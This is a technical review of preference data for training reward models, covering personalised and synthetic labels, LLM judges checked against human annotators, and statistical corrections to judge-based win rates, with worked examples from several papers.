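In the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting reward difference is the logarithm of the odds. In the second row, the friendlier answer's reward is higher by log(95/5) = 2.94 when it is longer and by log(65/35) = 0.62 when it is shorter. If F is the reward for being friendlier and L the reward for being longer, then F + L = 2.94 and F − L = 0.62, which gives F = 1.78 and L = 1.16. With random errors, both differences are log(80/20) = 1.39, so L is zero.

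Random errors in the labels stop the friendlier answer's lead in reward at 1.39. Without them, the lead would keep growing for as long as training continued. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model drifts too far from its original version, so a weaker reward changes the model less. But the reward still favours the right answers, and more labels make it more precise.

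When labelling errors are systematic, adding more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong preference. The reward model in the second row gives the longer of two equally friendly answers a 76% chance of winning. An answer that is one step less friendly but two steps longer scores 0.54 higher than the friendlier one (2 × 1.16 − 1.78). Reinforcement learning can then push the language model towards such answers, including some longer than any in the training pairs.

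Testing the reward model on more of GPT-4's labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because in both cases the model picks the friendlier answer in all 200 pairs and so matches 80% of GPT-4's labels.

In *Personalized Soups*, GPT-4 supplied only one of the four comparisons for each prompt, which reduces the effect of its biases. But the other three could have the same fault. If Tulu-30B wrote longer answers whenever it was prompted to be friendly, length would predict those labels too.

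### Four measures of a preference dataset

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets to see when personalisation helps. They used the *Personalized Soups* data; Reddit TL;DR, in which people chose between two summaries of a Reddit post; and Personal-LLM, in which eight existing reward models stand in for users. They kept only the five TL;DR annotators who had labelled the most pairs.

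They compare the datasets on four properties:

- Disagreement between users is the share of pairs on which at least one user differs from the others. A stricter version counts only pairs on which at least 30% of users differ from the majority.
- Consistency within a user is how far the same person's preferences stay stable over time and across similar cases.
- Minority users are those whose choices match the majority vote less than half the time.
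- Room for personalisation is the gap between the accuracy of an ordinary reward model and the users' own consistency, which limits how well any model can predict them.

| | Personalized Soups | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 8 reward models | 5 people |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs with strong disagreement | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Each user's match with the majority | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
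| Consistency | 1 | 1 | Unknown |

The near-total disagreement in *Personalized Soups* comes from its deliberately opposed preferences. Dong and colleagues consider this disagreement useful for comparing methods but warn that it may not generalise to real applications. The dataset also has no minority users, because with three pairs of opposed preferences, most votes should split three to three. The majority label is therefore nearly arbitrary and matches each user about half the time.

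A consistency of 1 is right for Personal-LLM because a reward model always gives the same answer the same score. It is an assumption for *Personalized Soups*, because GPT-4 labelled those pairs and LLM judges often reverse their verdicts on close pairs when the order of the answers is swapped. Dong and colleagues suggest that people's consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9.

Room for personalisation is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 in *Personalized Soups* and 1 − 0.74 = 0.26 in Personal-LLM. If TL;DR's annotators have a consistency of 0.9, the room there is also 0.9 − 0.64 = 0.26, which seems too high for people who mostly agree. The formula counts all of the ordinary reward model's mistakes as room for personalisation, including those unrelated to taste. On TL;DR, that model was right 64% of the time, while always picking the majority's choice would be right 81% to 87% of the time. So most of the gap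 comes from the model failing to predict what the annotators agreed on.

### Which methods work on which users

The table gives each method's average accuracy with the largest training set for each dataset. All of the methods build on Llama 2 7B.

| Method | Personalized Soups | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model, no user information | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| One shared model that sees a user ID | 50% | 72% | 61% |
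| A separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Learned numbers for each user, plus shared training (Li and colleagues) | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| A compressed summary of each user's choices (Poddar and colleagues) | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO, a small added network that learns from a few choices | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Three similar past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |

How well a method does on the opposed synthetic users only partly predicts how well it does on TL;DR's real annotators. The best and worst methods are the same on both datasets. Of the ten pairs among the other five methods, four have the same order on both datasets, five are reversed and one is tied on TL;DR. Some methods differ by only a point or two on TL;DR, so the order there is uncertain.

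Training a separate model for each user raises accuracy by 31 points over a shared model on *Personalized Soups* but lowers it by two points on TL;DR. With 1,000 training samples, which is closer to what a developer might have, separate models reach 74% accuracy on *Personalized Soups*, compared with 50% for the shared model, and 56% on TL;DR, compared with 59%. A shared model can learn from all users when they mostly agree, but it has nothing to learn when they contradict each other on every pair.

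Results on *Personalized Soups* can also understate how useful a method is. GPO scored barely above chance there, but on Personal-LLM it reached 83% for new users after seeing only 30 of their choices. The shared model scored 74% for these users, and separate models trained on the full data scored 85%.

A dataset without minority users also cannot show how well a method works for them. One Personal-LLM user agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared model predicted this user's choices correctly in 35% of cases, while separate models did so in 71%. The method by Li and colleagues had the highest average accuracy of any method, but its accuracy for this user was only 57%.

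TL;DR isn't an ideal stand-in for real users either. It has only five annotators, and choosing between two summaries probably depends less on taste than choosing between two jokes or two pieces of advice. Most chatbot users probably disagree with each other more than these annotators do, but far less than the simulated users. The *Personalized Soups* data are a reasonable test of whether a method can distinguish users with contradictory preferences, but a poor guide to how much the method would help real people.

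### Losses in safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also took a reward model that was already good at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers and trained it further on each dataset. They tested it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one is better for general reasons such as safety.

| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% | 96% |
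| Separate models, trained on Personalized Soups | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Shared model, trained on Personalized Soups | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| Separate models, trained on TL;DR | 93% | 84% | 97% |

The labels are a likelier cause of these losses than personalisation, although the paper calls them a "personalization tax". Personalisation can't be the main cause, because the shared model had no information about users and lost more than the separate models did. Half of the shared model's labels contradicted the other half, and some of the separate models learned to reward unfriendly answers or answers that only a specialist could follow, which often score worse on a general benchmark. On these figures, only the shared models, with or without a user ID, lost as much on safety as the abstract's upper figure of 20% "safety misalignment".

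### Stated factors and general helpfulness

Jang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in finished language models. When GPT-4 judged general helpfulness instead of the stated preferences, ordinary RLHF rose from last place among the six methods to first. The three methods trained on stated preferences were about as helpful as the original model, plain Tulu-7B, so they seem to have lost little helpfulness, but they did not improve on it as RLHF did.

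Jang and colleagues conclude that there is "no free lunch". Some loss of general helpfulness is unavoidable, because an answer that only a PhD student can follow is less helpful to nearly everyone else. If the user wants that answer, a low score for general helpfulness isn't a fault.

GPT-4 labelled the training data for both sides of the trade-off between general helpfulness and stated preferences, and it also judged the results. RLHF and the personalised methods each did well on the question GPT-4 had answered when labelling their training data. This could exaggerate the trade-off if the models learned GPT-4's habits as well as the intended quality. If general quality influenced GPT-4's factor verdicts, however, the two rankings would look more alike than they should. The crowdworkers judged only the stated preferences, so no human measured how much helpfulness the personalised models gave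 up.

### Trained on synthetic users, tested on real people

The best evidence for synthetic labels comes from a method that doesn't need them to describe any real person. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to infer a user's tastes from a few choices. Each training example shows up to eight of a synthetic user's earlier choices, followed by a new question with two answers. The model learns to favour the answer this user would choose. In use, a real person's choices replace the synthetic ones.

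For the main dataset, language models wrote 1,500 personas that vary in age, gender and location, along with everyday questions such as requests for a film or a recipe. To make the answers differ, the researchers had a model list several viewpoints on each question and write an answer from each. A judge then labelled pairs of answers according to the persona. The researchers showed it every pair in both orders and dropped those where its label changed.

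Many personas were too vague to determine a label. If a persona didn't mention diet, for example, a judge might choose vegan cake for it in one pair and a steakhouse in another. In such cases a model picked an answer at random and added a sentence to the persona that would justify the same choice in future. The labels' entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 0 for a certain label and 0.69 for a coin toss, fell from 0.64 to 0.13. That is like going from a 66–34 split between the two answers to a 97–3 split.

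This makes the labels reliable but not valid for any particular person, because some of the tastes were chosen at random. That may be enough for this method, since the model has to learn how choices reveal tastes, and it can learn that from made-up people with coherent tastes. The researchers also regenerated data when the users disagreed too much, so that the model could apply what it learned from one user to another. *Personalized Soups* instead makes its users disagree as much as possible.

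| Model | Judge | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training without user information | GPT-4o, for synthetic users | Untrained model | 72.4% |
| FSPO | GPT-4o, for synthetic users | Untrained model | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | GPT-4o, for synthetic users | Untrained model | 90.3% |
| FSPO | 50 real people | Untrained model | 68.2% |
| FSPO | 50 real people | Model that imitates answers from the dataset | 72.3% |

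The real participants made nine choices and then compared answers to 11 new questions. FSPO's win rate against the untrained model fell from 82.6% with synthetic users to 68.2% with real ones. Since 50% would mean no advantage, its lead shrank by nearly half. The abstract's figures of 87% and 70% are less comparable because the first averages over three tasks and the real participants tested only one.

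Invalid labels may not explain the whole drop. GPT-4o saw the full description of each synthetic user it judged for, and those users have no tastes beyond what the description implies, whereas real people have moods and knowledge that a model can't infer from a few choices. For the human study, Singh and colleagues also matched the answers' length, format and number of viewpoints, so some of FSPO's advantage in the synthetic test may have come from differences in those features.

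A 68% win rate with real people is still a good result for a model trained on synthetic users, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from personalisation. With synthetic users, a model trained on preferences without any user information already won 72.4% of the time, so more than two-thirds of FSPO's lead could come from generally better answers. The human study didn't include that model or show participants answers tailored to someone else's choices, which would have tested personalisation more directly.

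FSPO had no human evaluation on the two tasks closest to the factors in *Personalized Soups*. One task asks for explanations at different levels of education, and the other asks for reviews that are short or long and positive or negative. With GPT-4o as judge, FSPO won 97.8% of comparisons on the easier version of the education task. The questions in the human study were mostly about recommendations, and the researchers avoided political and moral topics.

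Singh and colleagues also applied the method to PRISM's recorded human choices. It correctly predicted 82.8% of held-out choices, compared with 61.7% for a model without user information. The training data appears to come from PRISM itself, so the result is evidence for the method more than for the synthetic labels.

### What a fixed budget buys

Synthetic labels can also be the better purchase even when they are worse than human ones. *Human or Synthetic?* compares the two at equal cost. It estimates that a human preference pair costs $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. A synthetic pair cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries, and nearly all of that went to the 32 votes by the labelling judge, Qwen-3-32B. So $100 buys 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic pairs on helpfulness. These labels mark which answer is better overall, so the study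 is only indirect evidence about factor labels.

The researchers trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers with reference answers from existing human datasets.

On helpfulness, most of the benefit from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, the win rate levelled off or fell. For Olmo-3-7B, it dropped from 88% to 79% at $1,000, where more answers also broke off mid-sentence. HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons between assistants' answers, made little difference up to $1,000. At $13,000, which buys 10,000 human pairs, it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. Human data may therefore be at least as good per pair on this task, but each pair costs about 130 times as much.

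On summaries, human data didn't match synthetic data at any budget. Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs and 53% after training on 12,000. Llama-3.1-8B's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Spending $13,000 on a mixture of the two gave Llama a win rate of only 52% to 56%, and mixing didn't clearly beat the better single source for any of the models.

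Training on SHP, which uses Reddit votes as labels, gave the worst results. All three models scored lower on helpfulness than their untrained versions, even after the researchers restricted the data to four subreddits and required a clear lead in votes. This is a reason for caution about using votes as labels for general helpfulness, but it doesn't test how well votes reflect a community's taste, because the models had learned to write like forum commenters and the judge compared their answers with an assistant's.

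All these results depend on gpt-oss-20b. Two of the paper's authors checked it by judging 50 comparisons for each task. The table gives the share on which they agreed, with kappa in brackets.

| | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two authors with each other | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| Judge with the first author | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Judge with the second author | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |

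The judge agreed with the authors about as well as they agreed with each other, but this is a low standard for summaries, where the authors barely agreed. With 50 comparisons, the margin of error on each percentage is at least about 12 points. The authors also knew what the study was about, and nobody compared Qwen-3-32B's training labels with human ones. If the labelling judge and the evaluation judge share biases that people don't have, the evaluation would unfairly favour models trained on synthetic data.

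The instructions for judging summaries may have added to that advantage. Under them, gpt-oss-20b had to put conciseness ahead of coverage and ignore whether a summary sounded human-written. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 213 for models trained on human data. People who care more about coverage might have preferred the longer summaries.

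## Checking and correcting judge labels with human data

Researchers can use a few hundred human labels to measure how often a judge is wrong and to correct a win rate for those errors. Both uses require labels from the right people.

### Whose labels to collect

The human labels should come from the people whose preference the judge's label is supposed to represent. For a factor label, these are annotators given the judge's instruction; for a simulated individual, the actual person; and for a community, members choosing for themselves. The pairs should also be a random sample of those the judge labels. If researchers leave out the closest pairs, as Dong and colleagues did with PRISM, the judge will look better than it is.

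Suppose a developer wants to know how often r/AskHistorians would prefer model A, which writes short answers, to model B, which writes long ones. The true figure is 35%. The judge picks A in 60% of pairs, and crowdworkers with no special interest in history pick A in 58%. Comparing the judge with the crowdworkers therefore shows almost no error, and correcting it to match them gives 58%, which is still 23 points too high. Hiring more crowdworkers would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 35%.

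Kumar and colleagues' annotators were closer to the target, but they were also guessing. Correcting GPT-4 with their labels would therefore bring it closer to their guesses, but not necessarily to the community's choices.

Crowdworkers can still be useful if the developer treats them as another imperfect judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) notes that its results apply to any cheap substitute for the real standard, including crowdworkers who stand in for experts. A developer who can recruit only 100 community members could therefore use their labels to correct a much larger set of crowdworker labels.

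Comparing judges with each other doesn't replace the human sample. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) screened three local judges for an AI coach for dental hygiene students by comparing them with two commercial models. On six of seven measures, two of the local judges agreed with the commercial models about as well as the commercial models agreed with each other. The researchers use this comparison only to decide which judges are worth an expert's time, because judges with the same bias can agree and all be wrong, as in LLMAdBench.

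### The alternative annotator test

People disagree too, so a judge doesn't have to match everyone to be useful. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether it matches a group of annotators about as well as one of the group's own members does. For preference pairs, the test works like this:

1. Leave out one annotator, say Anna.
2. For each pair, count how many of the remaining annotators chose the same response as the judge, and how many chose the same response as Anna.
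3. Calculate the judge's advantage probability, the share of pairs on which its count is at least as high as Anna's. Calculate Anna's in the same way. A tie counts for both.
4. Test whether the judge's advantage probability is significantly higher than Anna's minus an allowance, ε. If so, the judge wins against Anna.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

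Calderon and colleagues set a higher allowance when human labels cost more: 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

Suppose that, over 100 pairs, the judge matches the others better than Anna on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. Its advantage probability is 0.80 and hers is 0.85. If Anna is an expert, the judge wins because the gap of 0.05 is significantly smaller than 0.2 (p is about 0.007). If she is a crowdworker, the judge doesn't win because the gap isn't significantly smaller than 0.1 (p is about 0.20). A judge that passes is therefore good enough for its price but may still be somewhat worse than a person.

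The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, the set of chatbot comparisons that Zheng and colleagues had used to justify LLM judges. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 68% of pairs in that dataset, but it didn't win against any of the three experts in the main test.

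Results also varied with the quality being judged, even within one dataset. On summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. Developers should therefore run the test separately for each factor they need labelled. Including four worked examples in the prompt helped nearly all the models, while asking for step-by-step reasoning made the results worse in 45% of cases.

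#### An example with 288 participants

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check GPT-5-mini as a judge of persuasive arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each of 288 participants chose the better argument in ten pairs drawn from a pool of 50. GPT-5-mini's advantage probability was 0.841, and it agreed with the majority on 72.0% of pairs.

The judge's advantage probability of 0.841 is less impressive than it sounds, because ties count in its favour. Two participants agreed only 56% of the time, so a typical participant sided with the majority on at most about two-thirds of pairs. A judge that chose at random would side with the majority half the time, and when it sided with the minority, it would still tie with any left-out participant who had done the same. The 0.841 should therefore be compared with the roughly 0.66 that a random judge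 would score.

The 72.0% is 36 of the 50 pairs, with a margin of error of about 12 points. GPT-5-mini was therefore probably at least as good as a typical participant at predicting the group's choice, but the group's members barely agreed with each other. Bamberger and colleagues limit their conclusion to this one topic and judge.

Each participant saw only ten pairs, too few to test the judge reliably against each person separately. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to data in which different people label different items. The adapted test repeatedly draws a random set of items and a few human labels for each, replaces one of those labels with the judge's, and measures whether agreement among the labels falls. About 100 items are often enough, and language models passed in about half of the real-world tests. This design suits communities because few members will label a hundred pairs.

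### Correcting a win rate for known errors

A judge that passes a check against human labels can still distort a win rate if its errors favour one model. Dorner and colleagues show that, at 85% agreement with people, such errors could make a true win rate of 50% appear as 65% or 35%, and the direction can't be determined from the agreement rate alone.

A human-labelled sample does. Suppose a judge compares models A and B on behalf of a community. Its sensitivity is the share of pairs it gets right when the community prefers A, and its specificity is the share it gets right when the community prefers B. If the true win rate of A is θ, then:

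observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The judge's wins for A consist of real wins that it recognised and losses that it mistook for wins. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

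If the judge picks A in 60% of pairs, with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.70, A's true win rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.45, or 66.7%. The judge understated A's win rate here, but with the same error rates it would overstate any true win rate below about 55%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) comes with software that applies the correction and calculates a confidence interval.

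#### Why the formula fails for weak judges

GPT-4o predicted Reddit votes in PrefPalette with about 58% accuracy. If a judge with similar accuracy picks A in 55% of pairs, and its sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected win rate depends heavily on the exact accuracy researchers measure in the human sample.

| Measured accuracy | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| 54% | 113% |
| 58% | 81% |
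| 62% | 71% |

With 200 human-labelled pairs, the margin of error on an accuracy of 58% is about 7 points, so a researcher could easily get any of these results for the same judge. The denominator, 0.58 + 0.58 − 1, is only 0.16, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of more than six points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of this denominator, so the variance is about eight times as large here as for the judge in the earlier example, whose denominator was 0.45.

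An impossible result can also mean that the error rates come from the wrong kind of pairs. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy on Reddit comments isn't a sound basis for correcting GPT-4's verdicts on the answers that Kumar and colleagues' models wrote.

Error rates can also change with the models being compared. If a judge favours long answers, its sensitivity will be higher when A writes the longer answers than when B does. Measuring the rates once and using them for every pair of models takes less human labelling but can produce the wrong ranking. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a version of the correction that lets error rates differ between types of output.

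A developer who only wants to know whether A beats B can avoid the division. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the judge's error rates to adjust the threshold instead of the score. With a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.70, a true win rate of 50% would appear as 0.30 + (0.75 − 0.30) × 0.50 = 52.5%. To conclude that A beats B, the judge's win rate for A must be clearly above 52.5%, with an allowance for uncertainty in the error rates.

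### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction works with the average difference between the judge and people. In prediction-powered inference, the judge labels a large set of pairs, and people and the judge both label a small random sample:

estimate = judge's win rate on the large set + (human win rate on the sample − judge's win rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge picks A in 60% of pairs in the large set. In the sample, people pick A in 52% of pairs and the judge picks it in 58%. The judge picks A 6 points too often, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 0.60 + (0.52 − 0.58) = 0.54.

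This is correct on average even if the judge is poor, provided the sample is random and comes from the right people. It also has no small denominator that could magnify errors. *Bias and Uncertainty* cites simulations in which an improved version of the method outperformed the Rogan–Gladen formula most when the judge was weak.

But a correct average can still be imprecise. If the sample has 200 pairs and the judge disagrees with people on a quarter of them, the margin of error on the 54% is about 7 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 52% with practically the same margin, so the judge's thousands of extra labels add almost no precision. If the judge disagreed on only a tenth of the sample, the margin would fall to about 4 points.

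#### How much human labelling a judge can save

The improved version gives the judge less weight when its labels are less informative. With the best weight, the result is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. Dorner and colleagues show that the number of human labels this can save depends on the correlation r between the judge's labels and people's. With unlimited judge labels, the share of human labels still needed is 1 − r². The table uses this formula for the simple case in which people and the judge each pick A half the time, so r is twice the agreement rate minus 1.

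| Agreement with people | Correlation | Human labels needed in place of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.16 | 974 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 750 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 510 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 360 |

A judge that predicts a community's votes with 58% accuracy reduces the number of human labels needed by 26 in 1,000. Even the 85% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4, excluding ties, would reduce it by only about half.

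Dorner and colleagues' main result is that no unbiased correction can more than halve the number of human labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This limit applies to binary scores, and a slightly weaker version holds when the judge gives graded scores. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, they found larger reductions only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

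The condition is easiest to apply to questions with correct answers, because both the judge and the model can be scored on them. With matters of taste, it is less clear what it means for a judge to be more accurate than the model. But the number of human labels a judge can save still depends on how well its labels correlate with human ones, and judges correlate poorly with community votes. A developer who wants an accurate win rate for a subreddit therefore still needs nearly as many human labels as without a judge.

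### Correcting the labels themselves

These corrections fix an average but don't change the individual labels that a reward model trains on. To improve those labels, developers can train the judge on human choices or use human labels to decide which synthetic labels to keep.

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to judge pairs from UltraFeedback. The model wrote its reasoning and a verdict for each pair, and the researchers compared the verdict with the recorded label. Training only on reasoning that had led to the recorded label left accuracy at 67.4%, about the same as the untrained judge's 67.75%. Using DPO to favour that reasoning over reasoning that had led to the wrong label raised accuracy to 73.9%. On RewardBench, which the model hadn't trained on, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.9%.

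In one example of an error that training can correct, a user asks for two animals that live in the ocean, and one answer names two while the other names three. The untrained judge picks the longer list because it is more detailed, while the trained judge picks the answer that follows the request.

The UltraFeedback labels come from GPT-4's scores, so the first gain shows that a small judge can learn GPT-4's preferences. The same method would work with a community's choices, but the gain might be larger or smaller. Training can also make a judge worse at other tasks. After Mahan and colleagues trained a judge on maths, code and logic, its accuracy on the rest of RewardBench fell from 78% to 75%.

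#### Curation guided by human labels

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million existing preference pairs and used human labels to find the good ones. The process began with eight rounds of the following steps:

1. People check a set of pairs under a strict protocol.
2. A reward model trains on pairs labelled by language models, and the researchers test it on the human-checked pairs.
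3. For each human-checked pair, they retrieve similar unchecked pairs. They take eight if the reward model got the pair wrong, and fewer the more confident it was in the right answer.
4. Several language models vote on the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts.

The researchers then filtered the remaining millions of pairs automatically, using a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs as one of the filters. They kept 26 million pairs in total. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million pairs without this curation hadn't improved the reward model.

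To see which parts mattered, they ran separate tests on the first round. Scores are averages over several benchmarks, out of 100.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Language models filter the pairs without human examples | 0.1 |
| Similar human-checked examples added to their prompts | 0.9 |
| People filter the pairs | 2.3 |

The paper measures these gains from different starting points, so they can't be added together. Their ranking is still clear, though the 0.1 gain could be due to chance. Judges that checked synthetic labels on their own achieved almost nothing, and examples from people made them more useful.

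The instructions and tools given to the human annotators also mattered. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when annotators had a description of what the user wanted and guidelines for each pair, and 74.2 when they could use search engines and other language models. The three groups of pairs differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, so only the last gain clearly exceeds that difference.

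This is good evidence for careful checking, but the benchmarks mostly measure correctness, safety and instruction following. An annotator can use a search engine to spot a false claim, but not to predict whether r/AskOuija members will find an answer funny. Language models also wrote the first version of the guidelines, so the "human" labels weren't fully independent of the models. For community preferences, the equivalent of a human-checked example would be a pair that community members had judged themselves.

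Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of many pairs they had discarded and added them to the training data. This raised the average score of their best model from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that the original labels were probably wrong for many of these pairs. Reversing a label makes sense if one response is more accurate, but if people just have different tastes, it replaces one person's valid preference with another's.

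Curation doesn't remove every bias either. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested reward models and judges on 12 kinds of bias and found that a Skywork-Reward-V2 model was still highly susceptible to several of them.

### Labels for divided groups

All of these methods need care when people disagree for good reasons. In the alternative annotator test, the ideal judge always picks the majority's choice. If a community splits 60–40 on every pair, this judge gets a perfect advantage probability of 1, even though each label goes against the preference of 40% of the members. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test that respects minority opinions, and they call for other ways to assess human labels on subjective tasks.

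A correction can also hide disagreement between groups. Suppose a judge estimates that 60% of a community prefers A, but in the human sample 80% of long-standing members and 40% of newcomers prefer it. If the two groups are the same size, the overall human figure is also 60%, so the correction is zero even though the judge is 20 percentage points off for each group. Researchers can find this error only if they record who gave each label and calculate the correction separately for each group.

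A reward model can also learn how divided people are. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times and calculated a margin from the split:

m = |votes for A − 5| / 5

A 10–0 split gives a margin of 1, a 9–1 split gives 0.8 and a 5–5 split gives 0. They subtract the margin from the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

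If the chosen response scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 for an evenly split pair and 0.60 for a pair with a 9–1 vote. Training therefore pushes the rewards further apart when the votes are nearly unanimous than when they are divided.

The researchers tested whether the model's predictions matched the share of people who would prefer each response. The correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on 106 prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at about 0.80 on 44 prompts with a single correct answer.

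The human standard was weak, however, because it relied on three annotators' guesses about how many people out of ten would prefer each response. Padmakumar and colleagues found these estimates more reliable than the annotators' own votes. That is plausible, since three votes can't distinguish a 60–40 split from a 75–25 one. The ten synthetic votes have a similar weakness, because they come from one model answering the same question repeatedly and may measure its uncertainty more than real disagreement between people.

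The researchers say it would be better to base the margin on several people's judgements of each pair, but that relabelling existing datasets would cost too much. Community Alignment, published the following year, already has such judgements for some of its prompts, which would be enough to compare a synthetic margin with a human one.
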